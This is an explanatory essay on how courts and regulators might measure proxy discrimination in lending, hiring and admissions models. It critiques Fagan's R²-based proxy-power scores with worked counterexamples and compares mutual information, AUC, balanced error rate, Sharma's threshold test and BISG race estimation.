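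Indirect discrimination works through proxies. In Fagan's main example, a bank may not refuse loans because of marital status, but its model predicts default from two other inputs, a change of last name and the number of joint bank accounts. Together they explain all the variation in default. When a statistician adds marital status to the model, it explains all the variation and the two original inputs explain none, because they predicted default only as proxies for divorce. Fagan then supposes that military service predicts default just as well and is unrelated to marital status, in which case the bank should use it instead. More generally, a decision-maker should remove proxies whenever doing so doesn't reduce accuracy.

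The remaining premise, which Fagan asserts without proof, is that proxying adds up to a total for each model, its proxy power, and that the model with the lower total "will produce comparatively less indirect discriminatory effects". The proposal depends on this premise because it connects a score about inputs to the harm that matters at the third step. The marital-status example doesn't rely on it, because the new model in that example counts as less disparate if it recommends a loan to just one more divorcee, and anyone can check that by counting loans.

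### A ban on near-perfect proxies

The first of Fagan's three rules concerns inputs that are perfect or nearly perfect substitutes for a protected trait. If an accent indicates foreign birth 95% of the time, a university that knows this and rejects applicants for their accents is in effect rejecting them for their national origin. The rule can apply even when an input reveals the trait for only some applicants. Where high schools are heavily segregated, for example, a school's name might reveal race for 20% of applicants and little about the rest. Fagan would probably bar the use of school names even if only 100 of 40,000 applicants came from segregated schools, because places are limited and a preference for some applicants affects all of them.

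Fagan reasons that a decision-maker who knowingly keeps such an input, when others would serve the goal equally well, can only be using it to screen for the trait. That is disparate treatment, so this rule does not compare alternatives.

Courts have not gone as far based on a correlation alone. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), which Fagan cites, the Supreme Court upheld a hiring preference for veterans even though at least 98% of the veterans were men. A February 2026 decision about Philadelphia's selective high schools gives his proposal more support. According to Ogletree Deakins' *Third Circuit Finds Zip Codes May Be Impermissible Proxy for Race*, a federal appeals court held that the district's preference for some ZIP codes might be an unlawful proxy for race. But the court cited evidence of the policy's purpose as well as its impact.

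The rule also needs a definition of "near-perfect", and a single threshold would treat groups unequally. In *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, Sharma (2026) calculates how strong the evidence from an input must be to identify members of a group with 95% certainty. If the group makes up half of all applicants, the telltale value must be 19 times as common among members as among everyone else. This ratio rises to about 614 for a group that makes up 3% of applicants and falls to 4.75 for one that makes up 80%. A fixed threshold would therefore miss most proxies for small groups. Sharma, a researcher at Upstart, would instead fix the ratio and let the threshold vary with the group's size. At a ratio of 19, an input would count as a proxy for the 3% group once it identified members with 37% certainty.

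### The model with the least proxy power

Most proxies are only partial substitutes, and for these Fagan proposes a comparison. Among models that reach the goal equally well, the one with the least proxy power is the less discriminatory alternative. He measures how much an input explains by R-squared, the share of the variation in an outcome that a regression accounts for:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}$$

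Here $y_i$ is the outcome for person $i$, $\hat y_i$ is the regression's prediction and $\bar y$ is the average outcome. R² is 0 if the predictions are no better than guessing the average for everyone, and 1, or 100%, if they are perfect. For yes-or-no outcomes such as repayment, Fagan recommends McFadden's R², which compares how probable the actual outcomes were under the model and under a constant guess. Its scale is similar, but it is not a share of variation, so a value of 5% on one measure is not equivalent to 5% on the other.

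Fagan's main illustration builds on a study of about 250,000 credit purchases from Wayfair's German website. The researchers predicted default from eight traces that customers left online. Three described the customer's device, three described the email address, and the other two were the route to the site and the time of day. For example, the default rate was 1.79% for Android users and 0.69% for Mac users. For small loans, this digital footprint predicted default better than a credit score.

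Fagan adds hypothetical numbers to this study. Suppose the footprint model and a model based on credit score, income and age both predict repayment with 95% accuracy. If race indirectly explains 8% of the variation in repayment in the credit-score model and 5% in the footprint model, their proxy powers are 0.08 and 0.05. The footprint model is then the less discriminatory alternative.

In a hiring example, Fagan supposes that an employer ranks candidates by the profit they are expected to bring in, and that one input, undergraduate major, correlates with sex. The model picks 60 men and 40 women with that input, and 50 of each without it. Projected profit is $20 million either way, so the employer has to drop the input. As in the bank example, one can tell from the selections which model is less discriminatory without computing a proxy power score. Fagan maintains in a note that an input with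 no additional explanatory power has no discriminatory effect, but in this example the major adds nothing to projected profit and still moves ten jobs from women to men.

Fagan says less about alternatives that perform slightly worse. If a proxy brings in an extra $100 a year per employee but badly skews the workforce, he thinks intuition favors removing it. But he worries that even a small sacrifice of profit amounts to changing the employer's goal. He thinks courts might develop a standard of "practical equivalence", which would resemble the small performance margin that Black and colleagues propose.

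### Two ways to compute the score

Fagan offers two calculations, one as an intuition and the other as a method that can be accurate in some cases. The intuitive one multiplies each input's correlation with race by the input's importance for the outcome, then adds the products. The credit-score model's proxy power would be 0.08, for example, if the credit score had a correlation of 0.3 with race and explained 20% of repayment (0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06), income had a correlation of 0.2 with race and explained 10% of repayment (0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02), and age was unrelated to race.

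Fagan warns that this product score can be inaccurate, and it has at least three defects. First, it does not measure what he says proxy power measures. If race affects repayment only through the credit score, with the same correlation of 0.3, then race indirectly explains 0.3² × 20%, or 1.8%, of repayment, not the 6% that the product score gives.

The proxy power score can also depend on the order in which the analyst adds the inputs. Fagan suggests measuring each input's importance by adding inputs to a regression one at a time and noting how much each raises R². Suppose that credit score and income each explain 20% of the variation in repayment alone but only 30% together, and that their correlations with race are 0.3 and 0.1. If the analyst adds credit score first, the total is 0.3 × 20% + 0.1 × 10%, or 0.07. If the analyst adds income first, the total is 0.05. The model is the same in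 both cases, but the difference of 0.02 is most of the gap between Fagan's two lenders.

Finally, the sum leaves out any information about race that comes only from combining inputs. Yet Fagan's own introduction describes a college that uses test scores and volunteer hours together to keep out East Asian applicants.

His other calculation adds race to the model. In the footprint model, he regresses repayment on the inputs and finds, say, an R² of 65%. He then adds race as another input. If R² rises to 70%, "race explains 5 percent of repayment in the digital footprint model". If the same step adds more than 5 points to the credit-score model, the footprint model wins. In symbols, the added-race score is

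$$P = R^2(\text{inputs and race}) - R^2(\text{inputs})$$

This calculation avoids the problem of ordering the inputs, and Fagan uses it when he comes to set a cap.

### When one protected class gains and another loses

A model has a separate proxy power for every protected trait, and lowering one can raise another. Suppose including military service in a hiring model balances the numbers of men and women but leads to fewer offers for Native Americans. Fagan suggests choosing the model with the lowest average proxy power, taking into account how many candidates have each trait. If no Native Americans apply, the employer can safely use military service. He concedes that the trade-off becomes difficult as more Native Americans apply.

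A real trade-off of this kind appears in the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007). The Federal Reserve built a credit-scoring model with scores from 0 to 100, then re-estimated it with one input removed at a time. For most groups, removing an input moved the average score by a point or less. The main exception was the average age of a person's credit accounts. Among people with clean credit files, removing it raised the average score of those under 30 by 5.4 points and that of recent immigrants by 6.7 points. It also narrowed the gap between people under 30 and people aged 62 or older by about 7 points, which implies that the older group lost about 1.5 points. US credit law specifically protects applicants aged 62 or older, so a lender that dropped this input to help immigrants would partly disadvantage another protected group.

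A model can have a lower average proxy power than another and still be more discriminatory toward one group. Suppose one model has a proxy power of 0.02 for sex and 0.10 for race, while another has 0.07 for both. The first has the lower average, 0.06 compared with 0.07, but by Fagan's measure the second is less discriminatory toward Black applicants. A Black plaintiff who has proved a racial disparity needs an alternative that reduces that disparity, so a gain for women alone is not enough.

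R² makes matters worse for small groups. If a share $p$ of applicants belongs to a group, and its members' repayment rate is $d$ below everyone else's, membership explains this much of the variation in repayment:

$$R^2 = \frac{p(1-p)\,d^2}{\text{variance of repayment}}$$

Suppose 80% of all applicants repay, so the variance is 0.16, and the group's repayment rate is 20 points lower than other applicants'. Membership explains 6.25% of the variance in repayment if the group makes up half of all applicants, but only about 0.5% if it makes up 2%. A score built from R² will therefore tend to be low for a small group even when its members fare just as badly. Weighting the average by the number of applicants would reduce the group's influence further.

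### A 5 percent cap

Fagan's third rule is for close cases. He imagines a university with two equally effective admissions models, one with five inputs that correlate with race and another with ten. Adding race raises R² by 4 percentage points in the five-proxy model and by 6 in the ten-proxy model. Under a 5% cap, the university should use the five-proxy model. If both models were below 5%, a court would ignore the difference between them.

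A defendant could also stop searching once it found a model below the cap, which might appeal to lenders who complain that the search for alternatives has no end. Fagan expects caps to work best in stable fields such as lending and admissions, where past data predict the future well, and he thinks the cap might fall to 3% or rise to 6% with experience. He adds that a cap would block some proxies that improve performance only slightly, so courts would not have to weigh each small loss of accuracy against the reduction in discrimination.

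But he introduces the 5% as a margin of error for the difference between two models, and then applies it to the level of each model. If it is a margin of error, the university's two models are tied, because 4 and 6 differ by 2 points. The footprint and credit-score models would also be tied, at 0.05 and 0.08.

The choice of number is also less technical than Fagan makes it sound. Gamal (2026), in *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, argues that what counts as a racial proxy and how much racial difference to tolerate are moral and political choices that no statistical method can settle. Gamal's example is Meta's 2022 settlement with the Justice Department over housing advertisements. Meta agreed to narrow the difference between the audience eligible for an advertisement and the audience that saw it, but the settlement left Meta and the government to negotiate by how much. With better estimates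 of measurement error, a court could tell when two models are indistinguishable, but it would still have to decide how much indirect discrimination to allow.

### Measurable goals and competing algorithms

Fagan's proposal requires a goal that both sides can measure, because otherwise nobody can tell whether two models perform equally well. Fagan gives the example of a law school that wants 90% of its students to pass the bar exam. Harvard's aim to "train future leaders" does not qualify, since people disagree about who counts as a leader. Lending is the easiest case because everyone accepts that lenders want repayment.

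Employers seldom state their goals so clearly. Fagan would let the plaintiff guess the employer's goal, such as high profits or low turnover, and offer a model that serves it with less proxy power. If the judge found the guess reasonable, the employer would have to state its actual goals and their relative importance, and could answer with a better model of its own.

Fagan proposes comparing the parties' models through a contest, an idea he developed earlier with the legal scholar Saul Levmore. The court sets aside test data that resemble the defendant's applicants, possibly artificial records with the same statistical features. Each side builds an algorithm without seeing the test data, so neither can tailor its model to them. The algorithm that achieves the goal with the least proxy power wins.

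Fagan would leave the burden of finding an alternative on the plaintiff, while Black and colleagues would make the defendant show that it searched reasonably. He objects to their approach because a defendant has a strong incentive to stop searching early, and courts would need a long and complicated record to decide whether it had searched enough. He thinks plaintiffs could pay for an algorithm through class actions and contingency fees, or borrow one from a philanthropist. They would still need test data, which the defendant might have to provide.

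The comparison could also include decisions made by people. Suppose a committee considers 300 managers for promotion, 25 of them over 40, and promotes none of those 25. Without learning how the committee decided, a plaintiff could offer an algorithm that predicts the same profit with a better balance of ages. Fagan warns that a university might choose its students secretly and then fit an innocent-looking model to the results. He would either require universities to announce their algorithm in advance or break ties in favor of the model with fewer inputs.

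In the committee example, the plaintiff wins by comparing the ages of the people promoted. Fagan writes in a note that there is no need to locate the discriminatory inputs when algorithms compete, because "outputs can simply be compared". If so, the algorithms could be judged on selection rates alone, and a proxy-power score would have to provide information that those rates don't, or at least agree with them.

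### Why adding race ranks models backwards

Under Fagan's definitions, the added-race score fails that test when race explains 10% of the variation in repayment and another input, unrelated to race, explains a separate 10%. Model A uses an exact copy of race under another name, and Model B uses the unrelated input. Both models have an R² of 10%, so they are equally accurate.

Adding race to model A leaves R² at 10%, because the model already has that information, so its score is 0. Adding race to model B raises R² from 10% to 20%, so its score is 10 points. Under the minimum-proxy-power rule, a court would pick model A. Under a 5% cap, model A would pass and model B would fail.

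Suppose a lender has 1,000 white and 1,000 Black applicants. About 66% of the white applicants and 34% of the Black applicants would repay, so race explains 10% of the variation in repayment. The unrelated input is equally predictive, with repayment rates of 66% and 34% for its two values, but each value is equally common among white and Black applicants. If the lender makes 1,000 loans, it approves every white applicant and no Black applicants using model A, or 500 of each using model B. About 658 borrowers repay in either case. The adverse impact ratio is 0 for model A and 1 for model B, but the added-race score favors model A.

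In a note, Fagan correctly describes the rise in R² as the variation that race explains "uniquely or incrementally", beyond the other inputs. He infers that a smaller rise means less proxy power. But the better an input stands in for race, the less race adds to R², because the input already captures more of what race would explain.

The problem arises even without an exact copy. Every model in the table below has an R² of 10%, part of which comes from a proxy that predicts repayment only through race, and the rest from inputs unrelated to race.

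| Share of the variation in race that the proxy captures | R² from the proxy | R² from unrelated inputs | R² after adding race | Added-race score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (model B) | 0 | 10% | 20% | 10 points |
| 50% | 5% | 5% | 15% | 5 points |
| 90% | 9% | 1% | 11% | 1 point |
| 100% (model A) | 10% | 0 | 10% | 0 |

A lender, or either party in Fagan's contest, could exploit this by giving its model more inputs that track race, such as ZIP code, since adding race would then raise R² less. Fagan notices that adding race tends to raise R² more in models with few inputs than in models with many, but treats this as a reason to use the measure carefully.

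His rules also contradict each other here. The ban on near-perfect proxies would exclude model A, which the added-race score ranks first. The product score ranks the two models correctly, giving model A 0.10 (1 × 10%) and model B 0.

The measure also fails in the marital-status example. The change of last name and the joint bank accounts already explain all the variation in default, so adding marital status cannot raise R², and these perfect proxies score 0. The military-service model, which is supposed to be the improvement, also explains all the variation and scores 0. Finding such a replacement is impossible, though Fagan admits only that it is unlikely. If marital status and military service each determined default completely, each would reveal the other, so they could not be unrelated.

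The proxies in that example can be identified because they lose their predictive power once marital status enters the model. The usual regression test for proxies is similar. It compares the weight on a suspect input before and after the analyst adds the protected trait. If the weight shrinks when race is added, it had included some of race's effect. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, find this test in a draft Colorado insurance regulation and note that the Federal Trade Commission used the same logic in 2007 to study whether credit-based insurance scores stood in for race. The weight on model B's input would not change, while a near-copy of race would lose almost all its weight. If the input were an exact copy of race, the regression could not separate their effects, which would itself be a warning.

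Huang and Hooker applied the test to premiums quoted by 34 Illinois car insurers. Adding an indicator for ZIP codes with large minority populations shifted the weight on a measure of risk by 7% to 22%, and by more than 10% for 16 of the insurers. All 34 shifts were statistically significant under the correct formula. None would have been significant under the standard formula, which assumes that the regressions with and without the indicator are independent even though both use the same prices. The test examines one input at a time and does not produce a total for the whole model.

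### Counting the shared part instead

An obvious repair is to count the variation in repayment that race and the inputs explain in common:

$$S = R^2(\text{inputs}) + R^2(\text{race}) - R^2(\text{inputs and race})$$

The shared part is 10 + 10 − 10 = 10 points for model A and 10 + 10 − 20 = 0 points for model B. It identifies the copy of race as the proxy and the unrelated input as harmless, and it ranks every model in the table in the right order.

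The repair also shows how general the original error is. Substituting the definition of the added-race score $P$ gives

$$S = R^2(\text{race}) - P$$

For a given set of applicants, the R² of race alone is the same whichever model the lender uses, so a lower added-race score means a larger shared part. In Fagan's university example, suppose race alone explains 10% of student performance. The five-proxy model, with an added-race score of 4, shares 6 points with race. The ten-proxy model, with a score of 6, shares 4 points, even though it has more proxies.

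But the shared part can also fail. Suppose immigrants and US-born borrowers repay at the same rate, so national origin alone explains none of the variation in repayment. Within each group, people with longer US credit histories repay more often, but immigrants have shorter histories because they arrived recently. Model C uses the length of credit history and explains 10% of the variation in repayment. National origin accounts for half the variation in that input. When national origin is added to the model, the regression compares immigrants with other immigrants, and R² rises to 20%. The shared part is 10 + 0 − 20, or −10 points.

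A negative share of variation makes no sense as an amount of proxy power, and it also produces the wrong ranking. Model D uses an input that is unrelated to national origin and also explains 10% of repayment, so its shared part is 10 + 0 − 10, or 0. Model C has the lower score and would rank better, although it marks down immigrants who repay as often as everyone else. The added-trait score ranks this pair correctly, giving model C 10 points and model D 0. The two scores always rank models in opposite orders, so a court that switched from one to the other would correct some mistakes and introduce new ones.

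Neither score reflects how a model uses its inputs. Both come from a regression of actual repayment on the inputs, so two models with the same inputs get the same score even if they weigh those inputs differently and approve different people. The models that Hays and colleagues retrained on the same inputs differed widely in this way.

Fagan mentions one calculation that does involve the weights. An analyst fits a model with race included, then sets the weight on race to zero and predicts each person's outcome from the remaining inputs. Under certain conditions these predictions contain no indirect effect of race, so the analyst can find that effect by subtracting them from the original predictions. But Fagan cites research by Kristen Altenburger and Daniel Ho showing that the method is often valid only if race is independent of the other inputs, in which case the model would have no proxies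 for race.

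## Measuring how much a set of inputs reveals about protected class

Fagan's calculations mix how the inputs relate to race with how race relates to repayment. A simpler score would measure only how well someone could predict an applicant's race from the model's inputs. That would measure proxies in one of the several senses used by writers on discrimination.

### What counts as a proxy

Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, compares the definitions and concludes that no single one is correct. The word "proxy" describes a correlation in "ZIP code is a proxy for race in lending", but it describes something the model does in "the credit model uses ZIP code as a proxy for race".

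The broadest definition of a proxy counts any input that is statistically associated with the protected trait. Nearly everything correlates a little with race, so an auditor could go "proxy fishing" and label almost any input a proxy. The definition also counts a genetic test for the sickle-cell gene, because the result correlates with race, even though a doctor who uses the test to predict sickle-cell anemia is not using it as a stand-in for race.

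Narrower definitions also have odd results. One requires the proxy and the trait to predict each other. In a gym with separate locker rooms for men and women, the room a person uses is a proxy for sex under this definition. The locker number is not, because although it reveals sex just as well, nobody could guess it from a person's sex. Another definition requires the trait to cause the proxy. Under it, an employer who avoids high health costs by hiring only people willing to gather shopping carts is not using a proxy, because good health causes both the willingness and the low costs. The Federal Reserve's definition, as Sharma describes it, covers an input that predicts the outcome only through its association with a group, so the same input can be a proxy in a model of default but not in a model of fraud.

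*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024), building on Tschantz, distinguishes proxy capacity from proxy use. Proxy capacity is how well a protected trait can be recovered from one or more inputs. Proxy use is how much a model's output depends on what the inputs reveal about the trait. A photograph of a face has high proxy capacity for skin color, but a face-recognition system does not necessarily use that capacity to anyone's disadvantage. A score computed from the inputs alone measures only capacity, because measuring use requires access to the model.

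Weerts and colleagues also distinguish simple proxies, which are single inputs, from complex proxies, which are sets of inputs. Suppose a boys' school began to admit girls in 2000. Neither attendance at the school nor age reveals much about a person's sex on its own, but everyone who left the school before 2000 is male. The relevant quantity for comparing two models is how much all of a model's inputs together reveal about protected class, or the model's protected-class information.

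### The usual measures, on 300 applicants

Suppose 100 Black and 200 white people apply for a loan, and the lender records three things about each.

| Input | Value | Black applicants | White applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in the Eastside district | Yes | 60 | 40 |
| | No | 40 | 160 |
| Years at current address | Under 2 | 20 | 80 |
| | 2 to 10 | 60 | 40 |
| | Over 10 | 20 | 80 |
| Account at a particular credit union | Yes | 5 | 0 |
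| | No | 95 | 200 |

Correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relationship. For two yes-or-no variables it comes directly from the counts. For Eastside and race it is

$$\frac{60 \times 160 - 40 \times 40}{\sqrt{100 \times 200 \times 100 \times 200}} = 0.40$$

Mutual information measures how much an input reduces uncertainty about the trait. The unit is the bit, the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. If a share $p$ of a population belongs to a group, the uncertainty about one person's membership is

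$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A third of the applicants are Black, so the uncertainty $H$ is 0.918 bits before the lender knows anything else. Among Eastside residents, 60% are Black, so the uncertainty is 0.971 bits. Among everyone else, 20% are Black, so it is 0.722 bits. The weighted average is 0.805 bits, so the mutual information is 0.918 − 0.805 = 0.113 bits. The normalized form divides this by the original uncertainty, which gives 0.113 / 0.918, or 12%. The normalized form is 0% when the input reveals nothing about whether an applicant is Black and 100% when it determines this completely.

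The remaining approach is to train a model to predict race and see how well it does. Plain accuracy is misleading, because a model that classifies everyone as white is right 67% of the time. The balanced error rate avoids this by averaging the error rates of the two groups. A model that classifies Eastside residents as Black and everyone else as white misclassifies 40% of Black applicants and 20% of white applicants, so its balanced error rate is 0.30. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 0. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) introduced this measure to the study of disparate impact, with a test that predicts the protected trait from all the other inputs together.

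When a model scores how likely each applicant is to be Black, the area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen Black applicant scores higher than a randomly chosen white applicant, with ties counting half. For Eastside, the Black applicant scores higher in 48% of such pairs and ties in 44%, so the AUC is 0.48 + 0.44/2 = 0.70. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

| Input | Correlation (absolute) | Mutual information | Normalized | Best AUC | Best balanced error rate |
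|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastside | 0.40 | 0.113 bits | 12% | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Years at address | 0 | 0.113 bits | 12% | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Credit union | 0.18 | 0.027 bits | 3% | 0.525 | 0.475 |

Years at address reveals exactly as much about race as Eastside does, but its correlation with race is zero (coding the three ranges as 1, 2 and 3) because Black applicants are concentrated in the middle range. This matters in practice because lenders rely on correlation. A regulator told Black and colleagues that lenders sort inputs into green, yellow and red lists. Red inputs are banned and yellow ones need more analysis. But regulators have not said which measure to use or where to draw the lines.

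Mutual information detects any pattern, but it averages over everyone, so the credit union scores only 3% even though it identifies five applicants as Black with certainty. Mutual information also doesn't show which values are revealing. In the Adult census data, Weerts and colleagues found that a person's relationship to the head of the household had a mutual information with sex of 0.271. This input removes 43% of the uncertainty about sex, which totals only 0.636 in that dataset in the natural units they use. Their figure looks modest because they treat 1 as the maximum. They found the reason for it in the counts, where all but one of the 19,716 people listed as "Husband" were men, and all but three of the 2,331 listed as "Wife" were women.

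Of these measures, the balanced error rate discards the most information. Suppose 10 of 100 Black applicants and none of 200 white applicants have a certain kind of account, while 60 of the Black applicants and 100 of the white applicants own a car. The lowest achievable balanced error rate is 0.45 for both inputs, even though the account identifies ten people's race with certainty and car ownership identifies nobody's. Mutual information distinguishes the two inputs, at 0.055 bits for the account and 0.006 bits for car ownership.

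### Looking for the most revealing value

In November 2026 Sharma proposed a test that looks for the extreme instead of the average. The analyst divides an input's values into regions, such as ten equal groups of applicants ordered by income, and finds the region where the protected group's share is highest. The input is a proxy if that share reaches a threshold:

$$\max_R\, P(\text{member} \mid X \in R) \;\ge\; T = \frac{B\pi}{1-\pi+B\pi}$$

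Here $\pi$ is the group's share of all applicants, and $B$ is the required strength of evidence, meaning how many times as common the telltale values must be among members of the group as among everyone else. When $B$ is 19, this gives the 37% threshold for a group that makes up 3% of applicants.

In the table of 300 applicants, a third are Black, so the threshold is 19/21, or about 90%. The share of Black applicants peaks at 60% for both Eastside and years at address, which is evidence of strength 3, so both pass. The share reaches 100% for the credit union, but only five applicants have accounts there. Sharma recommends using a cautious lower estimate of the share, which for five out of five is about 69%, so the credit union passes too. It would take 19 account holders, all of them Black, for it to fail.

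The analyst chooses the size of the regions. Smaller regions reveal smaller pockets of a group but produce more false alarms. If every region holds one person, the highest share is always 100%.

Sharma compared the test with older measures on 10,000 artificial records in which the protected group made up 20%. In the first input, the group's share rose steadily with the value. In the second, it jumped in a single tenth of the values, near the middle. The third had a telltale value that only 1% of people shared. Sharma built each input so that its most revealing region was exactly at the 83% threshold.

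| Artificial input | Highest share found | Correlation | Mutual information | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.29 bits | 0.91 |
| Middle pocket | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.14 bits | 0.52 |
| Rare value | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.01 bits | 0.51 |

The test gave all three inputs similar scores, while the other measures varied widely. However, the comparison somewhat understates what the AUC can detect, because for the two continuous inputs Sharma ranked people by the raw value instead of training a model to predict membership. A model that could identify the middle pocket would have had an AUC of about 0.70. The rare value would still look harmless, because so few people have it.

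On the Adult data, the test flagged "Husband" as a proxy for men, "Wife" for women, and birth in China, India, Vietnam and several other countries for Asian and Pacific Islander people. Mutual information was higher for birth in the United States than for birth in any of those countries, because a US birthplace is evidence against being Asian or Pacific Islander and applies to most of the dataset. More debatably, the test also counted birth in the Dominican Republic as a proxy for the census category "Other" race, although about 80% of the people born there were not in that category. Because the category made up under 1% of the dataset, its adjusted threshold was only 14%.

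Sharma's test checks for evidence that someone belongs to a group, but an input's value can also show that they don't. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a country that bans same-sex marriage. Being married there proves that a person is not in the excluded group, but being unmarried is only weak evidence of belonging to it, because many straight people are unmarried too. The test would miss what being married reveals unless the analyst also ran it for straight applicants.

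### Adjusting an input instead of deleting it

A lender usually deletes an input that fails such a review and loses whatever accuracy it contributed. Sharma proposes altering the input instead. For example, a long credit history reveals that an applicant is old, but a lender could cap the recorded length at some number of years and keep the rest of the information.

The general method trains a second model, the adjuster, which computes a correction for each applicant from the other inputs:

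$$x_{\text{adjusted}} = x + g(\text{other inputs})$$

Training fits $g$ to minimize the highest share, with a penalty for large corrections. Training uses data on the protected trait, but the finished adjuster does not.

In tests on artificial data, the adjuster reduced the highest share by 35% to 72%, and every input that had failed the test then passed. The adjusted versions of the most predictive failing inputs kept 68% to 90% of the originals' improvement in AUC. Sharma also tried the method on 2018 census data from California, where the task was to predict who earned more than $50,000. Among people without a high-school diploma, at least 29% belonged to the category "some other race", compared with 12% of everyone. Deleting education reduced the model's AUC from 0.896 to 0.887. One adjusted version reduced the 29% to 16% and kept about three-quarters of education's contribution to AUC.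 But education failed the test only because Sharma lowered the required strength of evidence from 19 to 3, which lowered the threshold from 72% to 28%.

A more basic problem is that the lending model receives both the adjusted input and the other inputs. The correction depends only on the other inputs, so a flexible enough model can learn the correction and subtract it to recover the original value. The adjusted input reveals less about race by itself, but the whole set reveals exactly as much as before. Sharma acknowledges that the test covers only simple proxies and that several inputs could each pass and still reveal the group when combined.

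Upstart, Sharma's employer, funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods.

### Why two analysts get different numbers

Mutual information, the AUC and the balanced error rate can each measure how much a whole set of inputs reveals about protected class, so any of them could serve as a score for a model. But two competent analysts could get different values of any of these measures for the same inputs.

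The result depends first on the model the analyst trains to predict race. A logistic regression on years at address, with the ranges coded 1, 2 and 3, would have an AUC of 0.50, which is no better than chance. A decision tree, which can treat the middle range separately, would have an AUC of 0.70. Feldman and colleagues observe that a better classifier makes the test more sensitive. A party that wants a low score can therefore use a weak classifier. Weerts and colleagues suggest predicting the trait with the same type of model the lender uses for its decisions, so that the test can detect any pattern the lending model could use.

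In principle there is a best possible score that doesn't depend on the choice of predictor. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, show how to compute it from each person's probability of belonging to the group. The lowest achievable balanced error rate is the average over all applicants of

$$\frac{1}{2}\min\left(\frac{\eta}{\theta},\ \frac{1-\eta}{1-\theta}\right)$$

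where $\eta$ is a person's probability of membership given the inputs and $\theta$ is the group's share of the population. For an Eastside resident, $\eta$ is 0.6 and $\theta$ is 1/3, which gives half of 0.6, or 0.30. The result is the same for everyone else, so no predictor can do better than 0.30. With three possible values the analyst can read $\eta$ off the table. With 50 inputs, almost every applicant has a unique combination of values, and the analyst has to estimate $\eta$ with some model, which brings the choice of predictor back.

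Small samples can also make harmless inputs look revealing. Suppose the lender also records which of 50 ZIP codes each of the 300 applicants lives in, and ZIP code has nothing to do with race. Each ZIP code would have about six applicants, so by chance some would have mostly Black applicants and others none. The raw counts would show more than 0.1 bits of mutual information on average, about as much as Eastside really provides. Testing the predictor on people it was not trained on prevents most of this error. Weerts and colleagues note that searching across many inputs, groups and subgroups creates the same risk. All 23 people born in Laos in the Adult data were Asian or Pacific Islander, but Weerts and colleagues doubt that so few people are enough to establish a link.

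The AUC is harder to estimate for small protected groups. Ushio and colleagues prove a bound on the estimation error that applies even when an analyst knows everyone's exact probability of membership. With 10,000 applicants, it guarantees that the estimated AUC is within 0.04 of the best possible value for a group that makes up half of them, but only within 0.11 for a group that makes up 3%. Typical errors are smaller than these worst-case bounds, but many pairs of competing models would differ by less than 0.11.

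The same inputs can have different scores in different populations. Tschantz imagines an input that is unrelated to the trait worldwide, strongly related in the United States, unrelated in Georgia and strongly related in Atlanta. The score of a hiring tool sold worldwide but used mostly in Atlanta would depend on which of these populations it was measured in.

Some measures also change with the group's share of applicants. Suppose 60% of Black applicants and 20% of white applicants live in Eastside, as before, but only 3% of all applicants are Black. The best AUC is still 0.70, but mutual information falls from 0.113 to 0.016 bits, its normalized form from 12% to 8%, and the correlation from 0.40 to 0.17. A cap stated in bits would therefore be much more lenient toward proxies for small groups, like Fagan's cap on R².

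### When the lender has to guess applicants' race

All of these measures require the analyst to know each applicant's race. Mortgage lenders record it for federal reporting. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) explains that credit-card and car-loan companies generally may not ask for it. Regulators and lenders therefore estimate it.

The standard method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census data on surnames and addresses. Suppose 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60% are white, and Black Americans are three times as likely as white Americans to live in the applicant's neighborhood. The odds that the applicant is Black are then 40/60 × 3, or 2 to 1, which is a probability of 67%. The method assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race. Interviewees told Black and colleagues that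 many lenders adopted it after the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a paper on it. The Bureau also relied on it in a case that cost a major auto lender $98 million.

*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) describes predictions of race as generally accurate. The difficulty lies in how analysts use them, and the paper distinguishes two common practices. Thresholding treats a person with, say, a 61% probability of being Black as Black, while weighting counts that person as 61% Black.

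If the mistakes are unrelated to the inputs under test, they make every input look less revealing. Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019), in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, derive the exact effect for thresholded labels:

$$\text{measured AUC} = \tfrac{1}{2} + (a-b)\left(\text{true AUC} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Here $a$ is the share of people labeled Black who are Black, and $b$ is the share of people labeled white who are actually Black. If $a$ is 90% and $b$ is 10%, a true AUC of 0.70 appears as 0.66. The balanced error rate moves toward 0.5 by the same factor. Because the factor is the same for every set of inputs, two models would keep the same ranking, but a fixed cap would be too lenient.

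Sharma's test has the same weakness. Suppose half of all applicants are Black and $B$ is 19, so the threshold is 95%. Suppose also that the estimates average 0.9 for Black applicants and 0.1 for white ones. A region that is really 95% Black then appears to be 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 86% Black, and the input passes when it should fail. Sharma corrects for this by lowering the threshold to 86%. That requires a sample of applicants whose race is known, and it works only if the estimates are equally good at every value of the input.

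This condition fails for ZIP code or anything else related to address, because BISG has already used the address to estimate race. An example from Chen and colleagues shows how large the error can be. A rich neighborhood has 70 white and 30 Black applicants, and a poor one has 30 white and 70 Black applicants. Using only the neighborhood and a 50% threshold, the analyst labels everyone in the rich neighborhood white and everyone in the poor one Black. If the lender approves everyone in the rich neighborhood and nobody in the poor one, the true gap in approval rates is 40 percentage points, but the analyst finds a gap of 100 points.

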